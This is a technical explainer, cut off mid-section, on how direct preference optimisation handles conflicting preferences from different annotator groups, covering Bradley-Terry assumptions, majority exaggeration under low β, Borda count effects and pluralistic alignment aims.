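# Training language models on preferences from annotator groups whose values conflict

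## Direct preference optimisation and disagreement between annotator groups

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers apply it late in training, when the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

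In their standard form, both methods fit a single set of preferences to all annotators. Annotators often disagree, and some of their disagreements are between groups, meaning sets of annotators who share a recorded attribute such as country, party or gender. Researchers dispute what training should do when these groups' values conflict, and much of the dispute depends on how DPO works.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

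DPO learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one of which an annotator has marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Typically the developer samples both answers from the model that training will start from. In the usual notation, the prompt is $x$, the chosen answer is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected answer is $y_l$ (for "lose"). The pair doesn't record why the annotator preferred the chosen answer or how strongly.

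To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about how people make them. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of preferring one answer to another a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

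Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 raises that to 95%. The formula also gives the lead implied by annotators' choices. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer the first answer, its lead is ln 4, or about 1.39. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference.

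This formula has no term for the annotator. It uses one reward $r$ for everybody, so the model treats an 80–20 split as the result of a hundred people sharing that reward and choosing with some randomness. The split would be the same if 80 people firmly wanted one answer and 20 firmly wanted the other. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call the assumption that everyone shares one reward the preference homogeneity assumption. They also prove that, even when each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general describe the combined choices of people with different rewards.

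### The DPO loss, term by term

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to earn high reward without straying far from a reference model. The reference model is the frozen starting model, normally one that developers have already tuned on good example answers. Writing $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

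where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β (beta) sets the price of moving. This problem has a known exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it is impractical, since it sums over every possible answer. But Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

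$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and drops out when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is the implicit reward: β times the log of how much more likely the trained model makes an answer than the reference model did, up to a constant for each prompt. For a model in training, $\pi_\theta$, it is

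$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Putting that into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training drives down. For a dataset of $N$ preference pairs it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$

In this loss, the term with $y_w$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer, and the term with $y_l$ is that of the rejected one. Their difference is the margin, which σ converts into a predicted probability that an annotator would choose as this one did. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low. The sum, divided by $N$, averages over all the pairs, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The loss has no separate penalty for drift because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025)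 explains, the use of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ already limits it implicitly.

Smaller values of β allow more movement away from the reference model. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, so the ratio between them has grown by a factor of four. The predicted preference for the chosen answer is then 80% if β is 1, but only 53% if β is 0.1. At the lower value, the ratio would have to grow by a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million, for the prediction to reach 80%.

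Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update for each pair is weighted by $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. This weight is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong ordering. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the weight is one half for every pair. It then shrinks for pairs the model has learned to order correctly and grows for pairs it orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

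When two annotators label the same pair of responses in opposite ways, their labels push the probabilities of those responses in opposite directions. Pooled DPO trains one model on all annotators' pairs, with no record of who gave which label, so it learns a single margin between the two responses for both annotators.

### Error, vagueness and conflicting values

Annotators often give the same pair of answers opposite labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded cases where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference.

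Some disagreement between annotators is error: they get tired, hurry, or miss a factual mistake in a fluent answer. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Collecting more labels will average out the errors that are random.

Vague prompts produce a different kind of split. One HelpSteer2 prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer describes the server in the first person and the other prints a database command line, and both are reasonable interpretations of the request. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted a sample of the splits by hand and traced 20% in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2 to underspecified prompts. Answer length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44%,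 though a pair could have several causes. An instruction about length in the annotators' guidelines would settle many of those labels, but it would not change which answer each person liked.

Annotators' values conflict when they read the prompt the same way, notice the same things in both answers, and still choose differently because they care about different things. The nearest category in that hand-sorted sample is refusal on safety grounds, for example when the prompt asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. It was a factor in 16% of the MultiPref disagreements and none of the HelpSteer2 ones. So most disagreement in ordinary assistant data is about style and interpretation, and the raw disagreement rate overstates how much people's values conflict. Disagreement is better evidence of conflicting values when it is systematic, in Xu and Jurgens's sense of variation with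 a structure a model could learn, and when it persists after the prompt is clarified and annotators are asked again.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One group prefers an answer that affirms their faith and offers its support, while another prefers a secular answer about healing taking time. Neither group is mistaken, and no extra guideline could establish which answer is better. In Bradley-Terry terms, the spiritual answer's reward minus the secular answer's is positive for the first group and negative for the second, so a single reward difference cannot represent both groups' preferences.

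That example is invented, but polls contain real ones. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, report answers to a question about whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. In the United States, 41.2% of respondents chose the economy, compared with 83.08% in Russia. Counting everyone else as choosing democracy gives the economy a reward lead of about −0.36 for the Americans and +1.59 for the Russians. The signs are opposite, but about one in six Russian respondents did not choose the economy, so group membership changes the odds of an answer without determining it.

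### What it would mean to represent a split

A developer who wants a model to respect such differences needs to specify how the model should behave. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three possible aims.

Overton pluralism is the aim of presenting the range of reasonable views in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The window $W(x)$ is the set of all reasonable answers to prompt $x$, and an Overton-pluralistic model covers the whole set. If asked about democracy and the economy, it would set out the case for each reasonable answer. The window is hard to draw, since a careless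 boundary produces false balance.

The aim of steerable pluralism is a model that can faithfully take a specified group's perspective. The model receives a prompt $x$ and an attribute $a$, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, and its response must be consistent with $a$. If the model is told that the grieving user is religious, it gives the spiritual answer. Sorensen and colleagues see customisation as an important use. They also warn that broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes, and that somebody has to decide which attributes a model should refuse to adopt.

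Under distributional pluralism, a model's repeated answers to a question should vary in the same proportions as a population's views. With Russia as the reference population, a model asked the question about democracy 100 times should choose the economy about 83 times. This suits researchers who want to simulate a survey. It is less suitable for a general chatbot, which has no obvious reference population and would give harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. Rafailov and colleagues open their paper with a related worry: a model should be aware of a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Their example concerns a matter of fact, so the worry applies less to the grief prompt, where neither answer is wrong.

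In the October 2026 survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani also ask whose judgments define success: those of an aggregate population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Their example shows why the choice matters. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model that gives 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall share of 50% exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

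Finer groups would expose that error, but each would contain fewer respondents, making the estimates noisier. The literature covers the combinations of aim and reference unevenly. Of the 29 works Wu and Bodhwani found that specified both an aim and an empirically grounded human reference, only four concern Overton pluralism, and all four use an aggregate population as the reference.

### Where the evidence comes from

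Most of the experiments on conflicting groups draw on a few datasets, which differ in whether anyone ever judged a model's answer.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, on topics from abortion to automation, and gives the share of each of 60 demographic groups that chose each answer. Researchers who want preference pairs have to construct them from these survey answers.

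GlobalOpinionQA, the source of the democracy question, does the same across countries. Durmus and colleagues took 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, and tallied the answers by country. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) turned part of the dataset into synthetic preference pairs for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 paraphrased each question and wrote a reply for each possible answer. The researchers sampled the chosen replies in proportion to the country's real answers and the rejected replies at random.

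PRISM records judgments of actual model answers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected 8,011 conversations between 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models. Many of the conversations were about value-laden or controversial topics. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100, and ranking the scores yields preference pairs. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), each conversation continued after the opening turn with only the participant's highest-rated model, so later pairs compare two answers from the same model. Because every prompt has a single annotator, PRISM has no pairs judged by two groups.

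The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released, fills that gap. Its 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 choices. These too are real preferences, each with one chosen answer and three rejected ones. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the answers. The researchers instructed a model to write candidate answers that represent diverse values, because ordinary sampling had seldom given annotators answers that differed in this way.

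### Four views of what training should do

Researchers who accept that values conflict still draw different conclusions for training:

- A single model should serve the average person, which Shirali and colleagues interpret as maximising the average reward across user types, a user type being people who share one reward function, whether or not any recorded attribute marks them out.
- Training should protect the worst-served group, by giving extra weight to the groups whose preferences the model fits worst.
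- A model should adapt to each group, so that naming a group in the prompt, or switching to weights trained for it, changes the answer.
- A model should reproduce a group's range of opinion, which Yao and colleagues attempt with Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), a method that trains a model to match the spread of beliefs within a group.

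## What a single training run does with split preferences

The DPO loss determines how large a margin pooled DPO gives to a pair of answers that annotators disagree about. Take a prompt with two answers, A and B, that many annotators have compared. Let $p$ be the share who prefer A, and let $m$ be the implicit reward of A minus that of B. Each annotator who chose A adds $-\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss, and each who chose B adds $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The average loss on this prompt is therefore

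$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(m)-p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)=p$, which means $m=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Replacing $m$ with the definition of the implicit reward gives the odds that the trained model produces A rather than B:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

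Training multiplies the reference model's odds by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability and 70% of annotators prefer A, so the annotators' odds are 7 to 3. If β is 1, the trained model produces A 70% of the time. If β is 0.1, the exponent is 10 and the trained model's odds become about 4,800 to 1.

Developers mostly work at the low end. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the typical range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. With equal reference odds, the formula gives these odds of A over B:

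| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 520 million to 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 | about 10³⁷ to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1 million to 1 | about 10⁶⁰ to 1 |

The margin itself is accurate. The trained model's implicit rewards still predict that 70% of annotators would choose A, and anyone with access to both models' probabilities could work out the split. But users see only the answers, where the minority preference has almost disappeared. For a pair in which the annotator chose B, the margin falls from zero to −0.85 during training. Yao and colleagues saw similar falls for minority beliefs, in experiments that reflect the view that a model should reproduce a group's range of opinion.

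Training should work this way if all annotators share one reward and 30% of the labels are mistakes, because A is then the better answer for everyone and the model should nearly always give it. But if 70% of annotators want a secular answer to the grief prompt and 30% want a spiritual one, the same training makes the model give almost every user the secular answer, including religious users.

### Where real training departs from the formula

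The derivation assumes two answers, unlimited labels and a model flexible enough to reach any odds on any prompt. The example also assumed equal reference odds, which is unusual for whole answers. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in one 100-token answer is 10% more probable than its counterpart in another, the first answer is about 14,000 times as probable, which would outweigh a factor of 4,800. The formula gives the factor by which training multiplies the odds, so the final odds also depend on the reference odds.

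The formula also fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that both responses can lose probability while this ratio moves in the preferred direction. The lost probability goes to answers that no annotator compared, which the formula does not constrain.

A bigger departure is that developers rarely know $p$. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that developers instead observe noisy either-or labels. When a pair has only one label, as in PRISM, the observed share is 0% or 100%. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. A fully flexible model trained for long enough would completely favor the response chosen by whoever happened to label each prompt.

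That usually doesn't happen, because developers stop after a few passes through the data and all prompts share the same weights, so a label on one prompt also changes the answers to similar prompts. If a secular annotator labels one question about bereavement and a religious annotator labels another, the two labels partly offset each other. As a result, $p$ approximates the share of labels across a family of similar prompts. The approximation is reasonable, but the match is no longer exact and depends on how widely the model generalises from each label.

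β is also harder to interpret than the formula suggests, because it combines two quantities. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) writes it as $\beta=\lambda/s$, where λ is the penalty for moving away from the reference model and $s$ is the noise in annotators' choices. For the same λ, more decisive annotators imply a larger β. A β of 1 means only that λ equals $s$, so it isn't a neutral setting.

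Some experimental evidence suggests that raising β helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO runs on individual annotators' preferences exaggerated the disagreement between annotators. The disagreement rate was 93.9% with β at 0.1, 79.2% at 0.3 and 72.5% at 0.5. According to the paper, the stronger penalty reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove it. These runs kept the annotators' preferences separate, so they provide little evidence about pooling.

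### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell attribute the overweighting of majorities to the KL penalty, the term in the training goal that limits drift from the reference model. The penalty has two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the trained model, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when the trained model writes text that is improbable under the reference model. Because β multiplies both terms, lowering it to let the model move further from the reference also weakens the incentive for variety.

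Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own coefficient α and leaves β on the cross-entropy. The odds formula becomes

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

In ordinary DPO, α equals β. If α is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal odds, annotators who split 70–30 produce a model whose answers also split 70–30, however small β is.

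Without the KL penalty, the model would put all its probability on A, which has the higher reward, so calling the penalty the cause is a little misleading. At β = 0.1, the penalty is just weak compared with the reward. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which other researchers proposed to reduce overfitting in DPO, has the same kind of KL penalty but gives less extreme results because it maximises the probability of winning a comparison, which cannot exceed 1. In the closed-form solution that Chen and colleagues give for IPO, a penalty of 0.1 turns a 70–30 split into odds of about 7 to 1, where DPO produces 4,800 to 1. The narrower claim that one coefficient cannot set variety and closeness to the reference independently still holds.

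In the main experiment, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between chatbot answers. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three measures of quality. The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities of each next token. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations of measures, and it beat every sampling method they tried in six. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the model trained with standard DPO kept using the same name and family relationship. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but introduced many non-words. Soft Preference Learning gave similar variety with much less damage to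 the text.

Diversity also helped on hard problems. Given 128 attempts at each of the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, models trained with Soft Preference Learning found a correct answer to 58% of them, compared with 49% for standard DPO. Standard DPO did better on medium problems and on most of the easy ones. Soft Preference Learning also made models less overconfident on multiple-choice questions. These results are good evidence that the method restores variety, but not that its outputs represent a population.

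The experiment that came closest to testing conflicting values used the 60 statements of the Political Compass, an online test of political attitudes. Each model wrote 32 responses to each statement, and another model scored how strongly each response agreed with the statement. Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 2 produced a wider spread of positions than standard DPO. But the researchers measured only the width of the spread and had no survey to compare it with, so the result cannot show that the positions occurred in even roughly the right proportions.

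The settings that worked best were also some way from proportional. With β at 0.1, an α/β ratio of 2 puts α at 0.2, and a 70–30 split still becomes 69 to 1. Slocum and colleagues report that the method does best between standard DPO and full proportionality, because quality falls as α rises. They suggest noise as one reason. Raters disagree on 37% of the HH-RLHF data, much of it apparently at random, and a model that reproduced those proportions would reproduce the mistakes. Giving the majority some extra weight corrects for error, as a majority vote does. But the same α applies to every disagreement, including those that come from conflicting values rather than mistakes.

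### More than two answers: Borda count

Most prompts have many possible answers. If everyone's choices fit a single Bradley-Terry model, the odds formula extends to these prompts, and each answer's probability still depends on its reward. Choices from groups with conflicting values generally don't fit a single model, and then there is no known formula for the trained probabilities. Shirali and colleagues prove a weaker result that covers only the order of the answers. They build on *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which showed that learning a reward from such comparisons amounts to a voting rule called Borda count.

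In an election under Borda count, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below them. Here an answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from the answers in the dataset:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\Pr(y \succ y')\big]$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which the developer samples answers for comparison.

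The proof extends the two-answer calculation. The loss is lowest when every answer's predicted win rate against alternatives from $D$ equals its win rate among annotators. The predicted win rate rises with the answer's implicit reward, so an answer with a higher Borda count gets a higher implicit reward. This means that training raised its probability by a larger factor. The result holds for any β in the limit of unlimited data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that developers end up using a particular voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

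Win rates contain little information about how strongly annotators feel. An annotator who gets 4 more units of reward from one answer than from the other chooses it 98% of the time, and doubling the gap to 8 adds less than two percentage points. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count typically gives too little weight to very high and very low rewards for this reason. In their example, preference learning gave too little weight to information about Pell Grants, US government aid for students from poorer families, because the low-income students who cared a great deal about it were a minority.

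Shirali and colleagues give a starker case with two answers. Everyone values the first answer at 0.5. Nine in ten people slightly prefer the second and value it at 1, but the remaining tenth find it offensive and value it at −10. The first answer has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1, but the second wins 56% of comparisons. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model would give the second about 92% of the time.

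With three or more answers, pooling can also work against a majority. Suppose 41 of 100 annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another 10 rank them A, C, B, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with 51% of the vote, but B has the highest Borda count because it loses narrowly to A and beats C with 90%. Most people would probably call B the better compromise, since nearly half the annotators put A last. Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed sampling distribution a developer uses with IPO, which also ranks by Borda count, there are preferences under which an answer that beats every other answer head to head doesn't rank first.

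### Answers that nobody strongly favours

Borda count's leaning towards compromise has a less attractive side, which Shirali and colleagues call mediocrity promotion. They imagine three equally common user types judging summaries of different lengths:

| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
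| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but medium summaries have the highest Borda count. When medium is compared with short, the type that wants long summaries chooses medium 73% of the time, as does the type that slightly prefers medium, while the type that wants short summaries chooses medium only 5% of the time. Averaged over the three types, medium wins 50.3% of these comparisons, and it wins the same share against long. If alternatives come equally from all three lengths, the Borda count is about 0.502 for medium and 0.499 for each of the others.

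The example depends on that tiny margin. If the two strong preferences were 4.3 units instead of 4, medium would lose to both, and Borda count would agree with the average reward. The two resulting models would differ either way, because the ranking is close to a tie under Borda count but not under the average reward. With equal reference odds and β at 0.1, a model that maximised the average reward would write a medium summary less than 2% of the time, while pooled DPO would write one 36% of the time.

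Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran DPO in a small simulation. The simulation had 40 possible answers arranged in a circle and three user types whose ideal answers lay ten steps apart. Average reward was higher for answers near the two outer types' ideals, but the DPO-trained model favoured answers near the middle type's ideal.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the result

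Borda count depends on $D$, so the answers that a developer chooses to compare can change which answer wins. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common user types judge three answers:

| User type | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average reward and beats answer 1 in 50.2% of direct comparisons. If the developer samples answers 1 and 2 equally often and answer 3 only 2% of the time, Borda count ranks answer 2 first. Raising answer 3's share to 4% puts answer 1 first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Answer 1 beats answer 3 in 57% of comparisons, while answer 2 does so in only 52% because type A dislikes answer 2 more than answer 3. More comparisons with answer 3 therefore favor answer 1, and this effect remains even with unlimited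 data.

The amount of noise in annotators' choices also affects the ranking. With all three answers sampled equally, answer 1 ranks first. If the same people choose more randomly, so that each reward difference counts for half as much, answer 2 overtakes it. The win rates now reflect how strongly type B prefers answer 2, because they are no longer so close to 0% or 100%.

These numbers are invented and the margins are narrow, so real opinions may behave differently. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned to neither party or refused to say (7%) as user types, and estimated each group's rewards from the share that chose each option. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. It was the most common answer among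 Republicans and the second most common in the third group. When options were sampled equally, Borda count put "not too likely" first, although it was the second or third choice in every group. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some options to others changed the Borda winner.

The researchers then repeated the calculation for 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. Some change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them (20%) and the top option in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. These figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical one, because a solver searched for the smallest change that would reverse some pair of options. The researchers also did not train a model on the survey answers. Shirali and colleagues say that Borda count and the average reward gave the same ranking on most questions, possibly because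 the parties often answered in similar ways. The problem therefore affects a minority of questions, presumably including many of those on which groups disagree most.

If a model isn't flexible enough, how often each pair of answers is compared can distort training even when all annotators share one reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tests a toy model with three possible answers and only one parameter, so raising the first answer's probability lowers the second's. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the average reward and gave the second answer a 48% probability. With 50 comparisons between the first and third answers and five of each other pair, DPO gave the second answer 21% and the first 47%, which left the average reward lower than before training. Language models have billions of parameters but also vastly more possible answers, so they may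 have a similar problem.

The sampled answers usually come from a language model, often an earlier version of the one being trained. Chen and colleagues prove for IPO that, under certain patterns of preference, sampling more heavily from the answers people already prefer widens the gaps between the leading answers. They also study repeated rounds, in which the trained model generates the answers for the next round and serves as its reference model. Depending on the settings, the model can stabilise, oscillate or collapse onto a single answer, and they find similar behaviour with DPO.

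The odds formula shows that repetition matters even with two answers, because the multipliers compound when each round's model becomes the next round's reference. Ten rounds at β = 1 turn a 70–30 split into odds of 4,800 to 1, the same as a single round at β = 0.1.

### Which effects come from β, pooling and data collection

β controls how far a model exaggerates a lead but doesn't decide which answer has the lead. In the summary example, pooled DPO makes a medium summary 1% more likely than a short one at β = 1, and 3.6 times as likely at β = 0.01. Medium comes first in both cases. Raising β, or adding a separate α, would bring back some of the minority's answers without correcting a ranking that ignores strength of feeling.

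That ranking comes from pooling. No method can recover the average reward from anonymous labels, for reasons covered under the view that one model should serve the average person. Training a separate model for each group would stop one group's labels from cancelling another's, but each model would still exaggerate its own group's majority preference. For example, the Russian answers about democracy and the economy split 83% to 17% in favour of the economy. A model that started at equal odds and was trained only on those answers at β = 0.1 would end up favouring the economy by about 8 million to 1.

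Data collection determines $p$ as well as $D$. $p$ is a share of labels, which may differ from the share of people the model will serve. If two groups firmly disagree and one supplies 70% of the labels, the trained model favors that group's answer by 4,800 to 1 at β = 0.1. If the developer recruits equal numbers from both, the odds stay the same as in the reference model. With β this low, the mix of annotators largely determines whose answer the model gives.

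An experiment with a real language model suggests that pooling may matter less than ordinary training difficulties when the aim is a high average reward. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated user types who preferred different response lengths, and hid which type had supplied each label. A reward model trained on those labels ordered 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the true average reward. DPO on the same labels, using the open model Llama-3-8B, reached 67.4%. Since the reward model did much better with the same anonymous labels, pooling probably doesn't explain most of DPO's shortfall.

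## The view that one model should serve the average person

Pooled DPO can favour an answer that a tenth of people find offensive over one with a higher average reward. Shirali and colleagues consider this a failure because they think a single model should maximise the average reward across user types.

One argument for a single model is that the developer may not know which group a user belongs to. Someone who types "I'm struggling with a loss" hasn't said whether they are religious, and a model that infers this from the wording will sometimes be wrong. If nothing distinguishes two users, the model has to treat them alike, and the developer can only decide how to weigh their interests. Even when a model could tell users apart, adapting to them may be a mistake. Shirali and colleagues mention cases where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.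 On this view, a user who distrusts vaccines and one who trusts them would get the same account of the side effects.

### Why the average

A developer who trains one model for annotator types with different reward functions needs a rule that combines the types' rewards for an answer into a single score. Shirali and colleagues prove that preference data can determine how the rule ranks answers only if the rule is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant.

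Choices reveal only differences in reward. Suppose one user type values answers A and B at 4 and 1, and another values them at 2 and 3. A rule that maximises the less satisfied type's reward picks A, because the lower reward is 2 for A and 1 for B. Now add 6 to both of the first type's rewards, making them 10 and 7. That type chooses exactly as before, so no amount of choice data could distinguish the two cases, but the rule now picks B, because the lower reward is 2 for A and 3 for B. Nash social welfare, which multiplies the two types' rewards, has the same problem. A wins by 8 to 3 before the change, and B wins by 21 to 20 after it. The average reward is higher for A by 1 in both cases.

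The general proof requires the ranking to survive any such shift. The difference between two answers' scores can then depend only on the differences between their rewards, and the only well-behaved rules with that property are affine. The proof assumes that:

- the rule is continuous or monotone,
- there are enough possible answers for rewards to take any value in some interval,
- an answer's score depends only on the rewards for that answer.

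The result does not apply to Borda count, which violates the last assumption. It may also not apply to a worst-case rule that scores each group on a quantity without an arbitrary constant, such as the group's gain over the reference model. Supporters of worst-case training rely on this exception.

The theorem allows any set of weights, so it doesn't establish that everyone should count equally. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because they hold that unequal ones need a strong justification.

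### Why anonymous votes cannot reveal the average

Suppose each annotator labels one pair and the developer doesn't record who they are. In one population, everyone prefers A to B with probability 0.6, which corresponds to a reward 0.41 higher for A. In another, A's reward is 1.78 higher for 70% of people, and B's is 6 higher for the other 30%. The larger group chooses A 86% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so A gets 60% of the votes in both populations. But in the second, B's average reward is 0.55 higher than A's.

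The two datasets look identical, however many labels the developer collects. If the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, and β is 0.1, a model trained with pooled DPO would produce A about 58 times as often as B for both populations. For the first population, this ratio maximises average reward less the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. For the second, a model that maximised the same quantity would produce B about 250 times as often as A.

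Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They add people with no preference to an arbitrary population and scale up everyone else's rewards to keep the average the same. If 99% of people are then indifferent and the other 1% have rewards a hundred times as large, the vote between any two answers is within half a percentage point of 50–50. As the indifferent share grows, the labels from every population approach coin flips, so no algorithm is guaranteed to rank answers by average reward better than chance, even with only two answers and two user types. The result holds for any model of choice in which probabilities change smoothly with rewards, not just Bradley-Terry.

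### Using two labels from the same person

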